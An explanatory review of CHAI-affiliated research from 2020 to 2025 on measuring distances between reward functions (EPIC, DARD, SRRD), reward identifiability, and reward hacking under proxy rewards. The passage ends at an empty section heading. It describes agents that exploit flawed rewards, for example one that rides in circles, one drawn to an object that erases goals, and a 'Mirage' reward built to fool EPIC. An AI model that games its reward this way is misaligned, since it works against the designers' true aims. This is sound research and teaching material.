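# CHAI's research on comparing reward functions and preventing reward hacking, 2020 to 2025

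## Background: why an approximate reward function is hard to check and risky to optimize

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. A rule called the reward function gives each of the agent's steps a number, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total. A programmer can write an exact reward function for a board game, but nobody knows how to write one for driving through a city or giving good answers to questions. In those cases the agent trains on an approximation, which its designers hope is close enough. Between 2020 and 2025, researchers at or close to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how to check such approximations and how to train on them without making the results worse.

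### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state s. The agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a. The reward function R(s, a, s') gives that move a number. A policy is a rule that fixes how likely the agent is to take each action in each state, and a trajectory is the run of states and actions that results. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

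R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy has the highest average return.

In this model, the reward function is separate from the environment. It assigns a reward to every conceivable move from one state to another, including moves that the current environment makes impossible. An agent can therefore use the same reward function in a new environment, where the rewards for previously impossible moves may start to matter.

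Designers who write a reward function by hand usually end up with a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, which captures what they want. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a self-driving car. Its reward would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and other factors, many of them hard to measure, and the designer would have to weight them all. They also study a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true aim is a low total commute time, but a designer might reasonably reward average speed instead, since higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. That correlation may not hold after an agent has trained heavily to maximize speed.

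Hand-written rewards went wrong in this way long before CHAI existed. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), cite a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The experimenters rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but forgot to penalize it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

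The alternative is to learn the reward function from people. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which people's demonstrated behaviour is optimal. Other methods fit a reward function to people's judgments of which of two trajectories is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known application, uses a reward model of this kind to train a language model.

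Learned rewards are approximations too, for at least two reasons. First, the data may not determine the reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that two reward functions can produce exactly the same expert behaviour, in which case no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Second, the learning algorithm may rely on the wrong feature. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, describe a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the human driver brakes. The algorithm could learn to reward braking when the light is on, although the light is never the reason for braking.

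### What rollouts can and cannot reveal

People usually check a learned reward function for such errors with the rollout method, in which they train a policy on the reward function, run the policy, and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this often takes a lot of computation and can make a good reward function look bad or a bad one look good.

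A false negative occurs when the reward function is fine but the optimization algorithm fails to train the agent well. The agent behaves badly, and the researcher wrongly blames the reward function. Researchers cannot tell from rollouts alone whether the reward function or the algorithm caused the bad behavior.

A false positive is more worrying for safety, because the agent's good behavior hides the error in its reward function. Suppose the agent can reach three states, A, B and C, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward function also ranks A first, but it ranks C above B. While A is available, the agent goes there, as the user wants, and no rollout can expose the error. If the environment changes so that A is out of reach, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

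Regret is the true reward lost by following a policy instead of the best one available. It equals the best policy's return minus the chosen policy's return, both under the true reward. Suppose outcomes A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0 to the user. During testing the agent picks A, so the regret is 2 − 2 = 0. Once A is no longer available, the best outcome is B but the agent picks C, so the regret is 1 − 0 = 1. The rollout method can measure regret only in the test environment.

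Michaud and colleagues found a real reward function much like the one in the three-state thought experiment. Their agent moved around a small grid, shown to it as an 11-by-11 greyscale image, with one goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal block and 0 otherwise. They trained a neural network directly on correct reward labels, which are far cleaner data than people would supply, and it closely reproduced the true reward on ordinary moves. They then tested the network on edited images. When they deleted the goal block, the output was close to 1. When they showed two goal blocks with the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0. The network had apparently learned to give 1 whenever no goal block was visible, which in the original grid happens only when the agent is covering it.

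Policies trained on this reward still did well, even in a new version of the grid with two goals. There the network output about 0 on a goal and slightly less elsewhere, so goals still had the highest reward. Michaud and colleagues then imagine a grid containing an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. An agent optimizing the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn a true return of zero.

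A related failure can occur when researchers train a second policy on a learned reward. Some algorithms learn a reward function and a policy together, but that policy's performance is an unreliable test of the reward. Gleave and colleagues showed this in PointMaze, a task in which a point has to get around a wall to a goal. A policy trained on the true reward got a return of −5.19 (closer to zero is better). Two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, one of these algorithms, produced policies that got −5.43 and −5.05. New policies trained from scratch on the two learned rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. Each reward was probably reasonable for the moves made by the policy it was learned with, but poor for the moves a policy makes early in training.

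In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied this problem for rewards learned from preferences. They found that the severity of relearning failures can depend on the reward model's design and on which trajectories are in the training data, and they urged researchers to retrain policies as a routine check. Retraining is a better test than looking at the companion policy, but it still relies on rollouts. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on repaired proxy rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose monitoring. But the glucose policy got worse when it was trained for substantially more steps than the repair had used, so a reward function that passes a retraining test may still fail under longer training.

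### Potential shaping: when different numbers mean the same thing

Watching the agent is unreliable, and comparing the reward functions number by number also fails, because two functions can assign different rewards to nearly every move and still make the same behaviour optimal. Doubling every reward is a trivial example. The important example is potential shaping, which was developed to address the problem illustrated by the circling bicycle.

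Klassen's slides give a small example of that problem without discounting. A row of four states leads to a goal. Each step between these states has a reward of −1, and the final step into the goal has a reward of 100. To encourage progress, a designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward step within the row. A forward step then gives 2 and a backward step gives −1, so going forward and back gives a total of 1. The agent can repeat this forever, accumulating reward without reaching the goal.

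The loophole closes if each state has a potential, Φ(s), and the agent's bonus for each step is the change in potential. Suppose the four states have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3. Going forward and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus.

With discounting, the added term for a move from s to s' is γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The argument that it does no harm takes a few lines. Along a trajectory the added terms sum to

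[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) that follows, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on, until only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains after T steps. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best and near-best policies keep their ranking.

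Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, before Stuart Russell founded CHAI. They also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can change which policies are optimal unless more is known about the environment. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) develop the analogy with physics suggested by the word "potential". They show that potential shaping is formally a gradient in a version of calculus built for networks of states, and use this to strengthen the 1999 converse.

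A large numerical difference between a learned reward and the true reward may be harmless shaping, while a small one may reverse the order of B and C. A useful comparison therefore has to ignore the harmless part of the difference.

### The occupancy measure: where a policy spends its time

Comparing rewards is half of the subject. The other half concerns what happens when an agent optimizes an imperfect reward anyway, and for that it helps to know which moves a policy actually makes. The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of discounted time that it spends in each combination of state and action. Laidlaw and colleagues define it as

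μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum, over all times t, of γᵗ whenever the agent is in state s and takes action a.

The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose a robot has two states, dock and field, and γ = 0.9. It starts in the dock, where it can wait (reward 0) or leave (reward −1). Once in the field, it stays there and works for a reward of 2 per step. A policy that leaves at once spends a 0.1 share of its discounted time on leaving, which happens only at time zero, and the remaining 0.9 on working. Its average reward is therefore 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.7. Adding up the discounted rewards directly gives −1 + 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −1 + 18 = 17, and multiplying by (1 − γ) also gives 1.7. In general, a policy's return multiplied by (1 − γ) equals the average reward under its occupancy measure.

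Now suppose the robot leaves the dock with a probability of only one in ten at each step. The share of time it spends in the field falls to about 0.47, and its scaled return falls to about 0.89. Suppose also that the designer's proxy overstates the value of field work by 1 per step. The proxy then overstates the scaled return by about 0.47 for this slower policy and by 0.9 for the one that leaves promptly. An error in a reward function matters little when the policy rarely visits the states it affects, but training can make the policy spend more time in the states where the error is largest. When that lowers the true reward, the result is reward hacking.

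### CHAI and the authors

CHAI opened in August 2016 and received $5.6 million that month from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. It is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab and is funded by gifts from independent donors. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, describes its goal as turning AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", systems whose good behaviour people can prove as well as observe.

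"CHAI's research" is a loose label for these papers. Adam Gleave wrote the 2020 paper with Michael Dennis and Russell at Berkeley, Shane Legg at DeepMind, and Jan Leike at OpenAI. Gleave was affiliated with both Berkeley and DeepMind. CHAI's *Our People* page lists Gleave and Dennis as former doctoral students who finished in 2023.

The paper by Skalse and colleagues lists only Russell under CHAI. It lists Gleave under FAR AI, a safety research organisation he founded, and the other authors under Oxford and Melbourne. However, Joar Skalse and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts had both been CHAI interns, working with Gleave on the theory of reward learning.

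The paper by Laidlaw and colleagues, which began as a 2023 workshop paper and was finalized in 2025, lists only Berkeley's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science as an affiliation. But Anca Dragan is on CHAI's faculty, Cassidy Laidlaw has been a doctoral student there since 2020, and Shivam Singhal is a former CHAI intern, though Singhal's internship was on recommender systems.

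These researchers worked on three problems. The first was how to measure the distance between two reward functions without training a policy on either, which the 2020 paper does with a method called EPIC. The second was to find out which reward functions no amount of a given kind of data can distinguish, and when that ambiguity matters. The third was how to optimize a proxy reward without letting the true reward fall below what a known, acceptable policy already earns.

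## Measuring the distance between two reward functions without training a policy

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures the distance between any two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 whenever the functions differ only by potential shaping and a positive scaling factor, because neither changes which policies are optimal.

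### How EPIC works

The researcher first chooses a coverage distribution, a weighted set of transitions on which to compare the two rewards. One way to get it is to let an agent act at random and record its transitions. The choice matters because an error on a transition outside this set may not affect the distance.

Next, the researcher puts each reward function into a canonical form, in which all shaped versions of the same reward become identical:

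C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

Here E means an average, S and S' are states drawn independently from the same distribution, and A is an action drawn at random. Shaping R with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. The average reward for leaving s' then contains −Φ(s'), so adding γ times that average cancels the γΦ(s'). The average reward for leaving s contains −Φ(s), so subtracting it cancels the −Φ(s). These two corrections leave a constant that depends on the average potential. The last term removes that constant, along with any fixed amount added to every reward.

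The final step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over the coverage distribution and convert it to the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Perfectly correlated rewards have distance 0, uncorrelated rewards about 0.71, and exact opposites 1. Multiplying either reward by a positive number does not change ρ, so the distance is also unaffected by scale.

Suppose a world has two states, x and y, and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The original reward is 1 for arriving at y and 0 for arriving at x, regardless of the action taken. This reward is then shaped with the potential function Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 2, and the four possible moves are weighted equally.

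| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x to y | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| y to x | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| y to y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The original and shaped columns have a correlation of about 0.71, which gives a raw Pearson distance of about 0.38, even though the same behaviour is always best under both rewards. The shaped reward averages −1 for leaving y, 1 for leaving x, and 0 overall, so its canonical value for moving from x to y is 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5. Calculating the other entries in the same way gives both rewards the same canonical form, so the EPIC distance between them is 0. A reward of 1 for arriving at x instead would have a distance of 1 from the original.

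EPIC can also distinguish rewards that look the same in a rollout. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a three-by-three grid, one of which had a penalty of 4 for falling off a "cliff". Both rewards have the same optimal policy when every move goes as intended, but when the agent may slip, the best policy for the cliff reward takes a detour along the top row. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.27.

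These comparisons require a second reward function. In a benchmark, this can be the true reward, which is rarely available elsewhere. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a stand-in fitted to a large set of human data. EPIC is a pseudometric, meaning that it obeys the usual rules of distance but may be zero between functions that are not identical. Those rules include the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in lies within 0.05 of the true reward, a new reward at distance 0.1 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true reward. Using this bound still requires establishing how close the stand-in is to the true reward.

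### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Take two reward functions R and R̂ at distance D, in a world with finitely many states and actions. An agent that follows the best policy for R̂ loses, as measured by R, at most

16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ)

The factor ‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of R on the coverage distribution, which measures R's typical size. K measures how badly the coverage distribution underweights the moves that the two optimal policies make. If either policy makes some move with probability 1 at some moment, and the coverage distribution gives that move a weight of 1/50, K must be at least 50.

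The bound holds for any starting state and any dynamics, provided K is large enough to cover them, and it goes to zero as D does. At realistic distances it is very loose. A world with 9 states and 4 actions has 9 × 4 × 9 = 324 conceivable transitions, so with uniform coverage K can be as high as 324. At γ = 0.99 the bound becomes 518,400 × ‖R‖₂ × D. But if rewards lie between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100, so regret cannot exceed 200. With ‖R‖₂ close to 1, the bound is informative only for distances below roughly 0.0004. If the designer knows that each action leads to just one next state, excluding the impossible transitions reduces K to 36 and raises the threshold to about 0.0035. The best learned reward in Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment had a distance of 0.026.

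EPIC distance does not give a matching lower bound on regret. In an environment where every action sends the agent to a random state, all policies earn the same return, so regret is zero however wrong the reward function is. Later work on a successor called STARC also proved that EPIC is not sound under a stricter definition of soundness. The practical case for EPIC therefore depends mostly on whether its distances predict performance in experiments.

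### The maze experiment

The main experiment used PointMaze, in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four reward functions from synthetic data based on the true reward. They fitted a network directly to reward labels for the first and used comparisons between short trajectories for the second. They learned the other two with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) from 100,000 time steps of expert demonstrations. One AIRL reward depended on the state alone and the other on state and action.

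They calculated each reward's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions: moves by a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two. Then they trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in a test maze where the wall is in a different place, so a policy trained in the original maze runs into it.

| Reward function | EPIC distance, random | EPIC distance, expert | EPIC distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, test maze |
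|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances clearly separate the two usable learned rewards from the two AIRL rewards, and this separation holds in a test maze that was not used to calculate them. They are worse at ranking the usable rewards. The preference reward is two to three times as far from the true reward as the regression reward is, yet its policy did better in the test maze than the policies trained on either of those rewards. Four learned rewards in two well-separated groups are also weak evidence for finer predictions.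 However, Gleave and colleagues did find that distance and regret moved closely together while each reward model was training.

The AIRL rewards failed on moves that their companion policies seldom made. The choice of training data may also explain a result McKinney and colleagues got in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The longer they trained the policy that supplied trajectories for comparison, the better that policy ran and the worse new policies trained on the finished reward performed. In a small two-room grid, they removed such failures by averaging five reward models, which lowered the falsely high rewards that single models gave in the room the data rarely covered.

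### Two simpler methods, and a reward built to fool EPIC

Gleave and colleagues built two baselines for comparison because no established method existed. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) takes the Pearson distance between the total returns of whole episodes. Shaping doesn't affect this distance if all episodes share a starting state and either share a final state or run indefinitely. If the starting state varies, the −Φ(s₀) term that shaping adds to the return also varies, and the distance can take almost any value. Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) looks among all the rewards equivalent to one function for the one numerically closest to the other function. It searches by gradient descent, which often stops short of the true minimum.

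ERC and NPEC both failed an easy test in PointMass, where a point moves along a line towards the origin. A sparse reward and its shaped version should have distance 0. EPIC put them less than 0.001 apart, ERC 0.56 and NPEC 0.58. In PointMaze, NPEC also depended heavily on the coverage distribution. It put the state-only AIRL reward 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward under random moves, but only twice as far under expert moves. EPIC's distances for the learned rewards varied by less than a factor of two, and their order stayed the same. ERC's one advantage was that in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it gave lower distances to running and backflipping rewards that shared a direction, while EPIC put every such pair at about 0.71.

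Analytics India Magazine reported the researchers' claim that EPIC was 1,000 times faster than alternative evaluation methods. In the paper's timings, only a quick version of EPIC comes close to that figure. With 4,096 samples in each of its two batches, it took 17 seconds to make 25 comparisons in PointMass, while training policies took just over four hours, or about 870 times as long. The full version used 32,768 samples per batch and about a billion reward evaluations, and it took nearly two hours, about half as long as training. The quick version's 95 percent confidence intervals were at most 0.023 wide, which is narrow enough to tell a good reward from a bad one but not to separate two good ones.

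The last row of the maze table shows Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to break their own method. It is identical to the true reward except near one "mirage" state on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random moves rarely reach that state and expert moves almost never do, so under those two distributions Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any learned reward does. Policies trained on Mirage did as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL reward. The mixture exposed the error because expert moves took the agent around the wall and random moves then took it away from the goal.

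Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, and note that any method that treats the reward as a black box gives information only about the transitions it tests. Narrow coverage can also make a good reward look bad. When they confined the random agent to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the regression reward's distance rose to 0.705, above the 0.558 of the state-and-action AIRL reward. A researcher who does not know where a reward is wrong cannot be sure that the coverage is broad enough.

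### Impossible transitions, and DARD as a remedy

Even with well-chosen coverage, EPIC has trouble with learned rewards. The canonical form averages over next states drawn independently of the current state, so it needs rewards for moves that cannot happen, such as a home robot teleporting across the room. A hand-written formula may give a sensible number for such a move, but a neural network trained only on possible moves may give any number at all, and that number enters the average. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, most of them at the Toyota Research Institute, make this their main objection to EPIC in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022).

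Wulfe and colleagues demonstrated the problem in Bouncing Balls, a task in which an agent steers to a goal among moving obstacles. One of their rewards was a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. Policies trained on it did well because they never encountered the noise, but its EPIC distance under random coverage was 0.642. A network fitted to the shaped reward also trained good policies and had a distance of 0.690. When they trained the network on shuffled transitions, including impossible ones, its distance fell to 0.014. This comparison is the strongest part of their case because it isolates the network's outputs on impossible transitions as the cause of the high distance.

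Their most quoted result comes from Reacher, a simulated robot arm. Policies trained on a regression reward earned an average return of 82.3, while those trained on a preference reward earned 32.8. Yet the preference reward had the smaller EPIC distance from the true reward, 0.165 against 0.182. The standard errors, 0.004 and 0.011, come from only five runs, and the gap of 0.017 is about one and a half times their combined value. With expert coverage, the distances are closer still, at 0.170 and 0.175. It is safer to conclude that EPIC could not distinguish the two rewards than that it reliably ranked them in the wrong order, although for a user choosing between them that is nearly as bad.

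Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps the Pearson distance and changes the canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

DARD uses a model of the environment to generate the next states. S' is a state that the agent could reach from s, and S'' is one that it could reach from s'. Shaping still cancels, and the first two averages contain only possible moves. The last average pairs S' with an S'' that may not be reachable from it, but the two states are at least close together. In Reacher, DARD gave the regression reward a distance of 0.050 and the preference reward a distance of 0.064. This ordering is correct, and the difference is well above the standard errors. Results were mostly similar when a neural network learned the environment model from data.

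In exchange, DARD requires a model of the environment and assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same after deployment. EPIC includes impossible moves because a new environment might make them possible. Errors in DARD's model can also hide errors in the reward. Wulfe and colleagues describe a driving model that never predicts collisions. Two rewards that disagree only about collisions may then appear equivalent, unless the comparison data happen to include collisions.

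DARD also works poorly when nearby moves all earn nearly the same reward, as happens when the reward is the negative distance to a goal and each time step is short. DARD compares a move with its neighbours, so in this case most of what remains after the comparison is noise in the learned model. In PointMaze, a regression reward with an EPIC distance of 0.015 had a DARD distance of 0.195. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times as long, the DARD distance fell to 0.016.

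This weakness limits how much the favourable results prove. Wulfe and colleagues lengthened the time steps in Reacher and added a reward for reaching the goal so that nearby moves would differ enough. In Bouncing Balls, they chose input features for the reward network that would make impossible moves a problem. The objection to EPIC still holds, but DARD's advantage comes from tasks that were adapted to show it.

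### Later uses and sparse data

Gleave and colleagues presented EPIC as a spotlight paper at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations. Researchers at first used it mainly as intended, to evaluate learned rewards. In *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022) at Berkeley used it to choose skills for robots. Their robots first practise a wide range of skills without any particular task, and each skill has its own internal reward function. Researchers usually choose a skill for a new task by trying several in the environment. Adeniji and colleagues instead search, without trials in the environment, for the skill whose internal reward has the smallest EPIC distance to the task's reward.

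In a task where a robot arm pushes a block, the skill chosen by their best search method scored 80.2 before any further training, compared with 75.4 for the best method that used trials and 51.5 for a random choice. In a reaching task it scored 95.9, slightly below the 97.3 from a simple sweep through ten skills. Using trials worked better for operating a light switch, scoring 208 against 187. All scores are averages over three runs. The method needs the task's reward function in a form it can evaluate anywhere. The distances were accurate enough to pick useful skills, even though the internal rewards were learned networks and the search evaluated them on pairs of states drawn at random from the workspace. Wulfe and colleagues' objection gives reason to expect problems under those conditions.

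A more recent criticism of EPIC is that its usual estimate fails when data is missing. In many applications, a researcher has only a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot get the reward for any others. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a ten-by-ten grid, which has 10,000 pairs of states, though an agent that moves one square at a time makes fewer than 400 distinct transitions. The usual estimate divides each sum of rewards by the total number of transitions, including those with no recorded reward, so the averages are wrong and the shaping no longer cancels.

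Nyanhongo and colleagues measured how missing transitions affect a reward's canonical value in a world with eight states. They shaped the same reward in 1,000 random ways and calculated the canonical value of one transition each time. With complete data, the value never changed. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77 percent missing, although the unshaped reward was only 1.

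Their own measure, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds four more averages to the canonical form, computed from consecutive states in the recorded data. They proved that the upper bound on error from leftover shaping is lower for SRRD than for DARD or EPIC if the data cover nearly all the moves that follow the environment's normal course. In grid experiments that allowed only moves to neighbouring squares, EPIC did little better than a plain Pearson distance with no canonical form, while SRRD came much closer to the correct distance of 0.

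The researchers' main practical test was to identify which agent had produced a given reward function by finding the most similar rewards among labelled examples. They ran it on seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. Many of the gains were only a few percentage points, and they tended to be larger for hand-specified rewards, some of which the researchers had deliberately shaped. EPIC was designed to predict whether a reward will train a good policy, and these experiments did not test that kind of prediction.

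## Finding out which reward functions the data cannot tell apart

A researcher can use EPIC to measure how far a learned reward is from the true one, but not to determine whether more data would reduce that distance. Some errors remain no matter how much data of a given kind the researcher collects. Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions remain possible given the common kinds of data, and when the choice among them matters.

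### Comparing two lists of changes

They treat each kind of data as a function f that turns a reward function into data. If people demonstrate a task, for example, f(R) is the behaviour of an expert who is pursuing R. With unlimited data, a learning algorithm finds out f(R) exactly, but it may settle on any reward function R' for which f(R') = f(R). The intended use is a second function, g. If the reward will train an agent, g(R) is the set of optimal policies for R. The data is good enough for this use if, for every pair of reward functions,

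f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

A researcher can check whether the data determines the optimal policies by listing every change to a reward function that leaves the data the same, and every change that leaves the optimal policies the same. If everything on the first list is also on the second, all reward functions that fit the data have the same optimal policies, so any of them can be used.

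S'-redistribution, like potential shaping and positive scaling, leaves the optimal policies the same. It changes the rewards for an action's possible next states but keeps their average the same. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal odds. Rewards of 1 for X and 1 for Y average 1, as do rewards of 10 for X and −8 for Y, so every policy has the same expected return under both. Impossible transitions have no weight in the average, so their rewards can change freely.

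Many other changes keep the same actions optimal. One can pick any number Ψ(s) for each state, then set the rewards so that the average of R(s, a, S') + γΨ(S') equals Ψ(s) for the optimal actions and is lower by any amount for the rest.

Two of the models of human data in the table below allow for mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational expert in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where A(s, a) is the action's expected return minus that of the best available action. In noisy comparisons, a person prefers a trajectory with return G₂ to one with return G₁ with probability exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)). In both models, a larger β means fewer mistakes.

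| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Changes to impossible moves | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; changes to unreachable moves | Yes |
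| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling and changes to impossible moves; in some environments, any change that keeps zero at zero and the rewards in order | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least positive scaling and the changes listed for noisy comparisons of full trajectories; the paper leaves the full list open | Not always |

The entry for optimal demonstrations assumes that the expert takes each optimal action some of the time. Otherwise a reward of zero everywhere would explain any behaviour, since it makes all actions equally good.

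### Why noisy comparisons reveal more

An algorithm can learn more from a judge who makes mistakes than from one who never does, because a perfect judge's comparisons reveal only the order of the outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 10 under one reward function and 0, 9 and 10 under another. A perfect judge ranks them in the same order under both. But a fifty-fifty gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worth 5 on average, so it is better than the middle outcome under the first function and worse under the second. An agent whose actions have random results regularly faces such gambles, so knowing only the order may not be enough to find an optimal policy.

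A Boltzmann judge with β = 0.5 would choose the top outcome over the middle one about 99 percent of the time under the first function and 62 percent under the second. The algorithm can calculate the difference in payoff from the frequency p of that choice, using the formula (1/β) log(p / (1 − p)).

This depends on the exact form of the noise. A judge who picks the worse outcome 10 percent of the time, however much worse it is, reveals only the order of the outcomes. The algorithm also needs to know β, because doubling β and halving every reward produces the same choices. The result for fragments also requires the judge to compare a single move with an empty fragment, which is how the algorithm learns that move's reward on its own. If the judge only compares fragments of equal length, adding a constant to every reward changes none of the answers. Skalse and colleagues left such restrictions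 on length to future work.

Noiseless comparisons can sometimes reveal the relative sizes of rewards too. In a world with one state and two actions whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ, taking the second action once ties exactly with taking the first twice, which fixes the ratio between the rewards. A later theorem shows that if γ is at least 0.5, noiseless comparisons of all conceivable trajectories, including impossible ones, determine the reward up to positive scaling and harmless shaping.

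Combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out reward functions that the other does not. Most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) had already shown that demonstrations from one class of noisy experts determine the reward up to a constant if they are collected under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

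### Using a learned reward in a new environment

S'-redistribution is harmless only while the transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose the agent can choose between the risky action that leads to X or Y and a safe action that always earns 2. The true reward is 1 for both X and Y, but the algorithm has learned 10 for X and −8 for Y. When X and Y are equally likely, the risky action averages 1 under both functions, so the agent chooses the safe action. If the agent moves to an environment where the probabilities are 0.9 for X and 0.1 for Y, the true average is still 1, but the learned average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−8) = 8.2. The agent therefore switches to the risky action and earns 1 less in true reward each time.

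Skalse and colleagues proved that the learned average in the new environment could be any number at all. For it to be L, the learned rewards x and y must satisfy

0.5x + 0.5y = 1

0.9x + 0.1y = L

These equations always have a solution because the two sets of odds differ. For L = −100, the solution is x = −125.25 and y = 127.25. The same argument applies to every state and action whose odds change. It covers any data that depends only on the expected return of each action, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrations. Noisy trajectory comparisons avoid this problem for moves that were reachable in training, because they give separate information about X and Y.

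The theorem allows rewards of any size, and limiting their size reduces the danger. If the probabilities shift only from 0.5 each to 0.51 and 0.49, a learned average of 8.2 requires rewards of 361 and −359. With rewards of 10 and −8, the same shift raises the average only from 1 to 1.18.

Researchers can also rule out S'-redistribution by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and action. But then the algorithm cannot represent a person who cares where the action leads, unless the state description includes that information.

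### What the theorems assume

The results apply to finite environments that the agent fully observes. They also assume unlimited data, so they give an upper limit on what an algorithm can learn rather than an estimate of what it will learn from, say, 1,000 comparisons.

The least realistic assumption is that people behave exactly as the algorithm's model predicts. Nobody is perfectly Boltzmann-rational, and the information about sizes comes entirely from the assumed pattern of mistakes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) addresses this problem. Later analysis concluded that a very mild error in the model of the human can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Each "yes" in the table therefore describes the best case, in which the model of the human is exactly right.

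### From invariances to a distance

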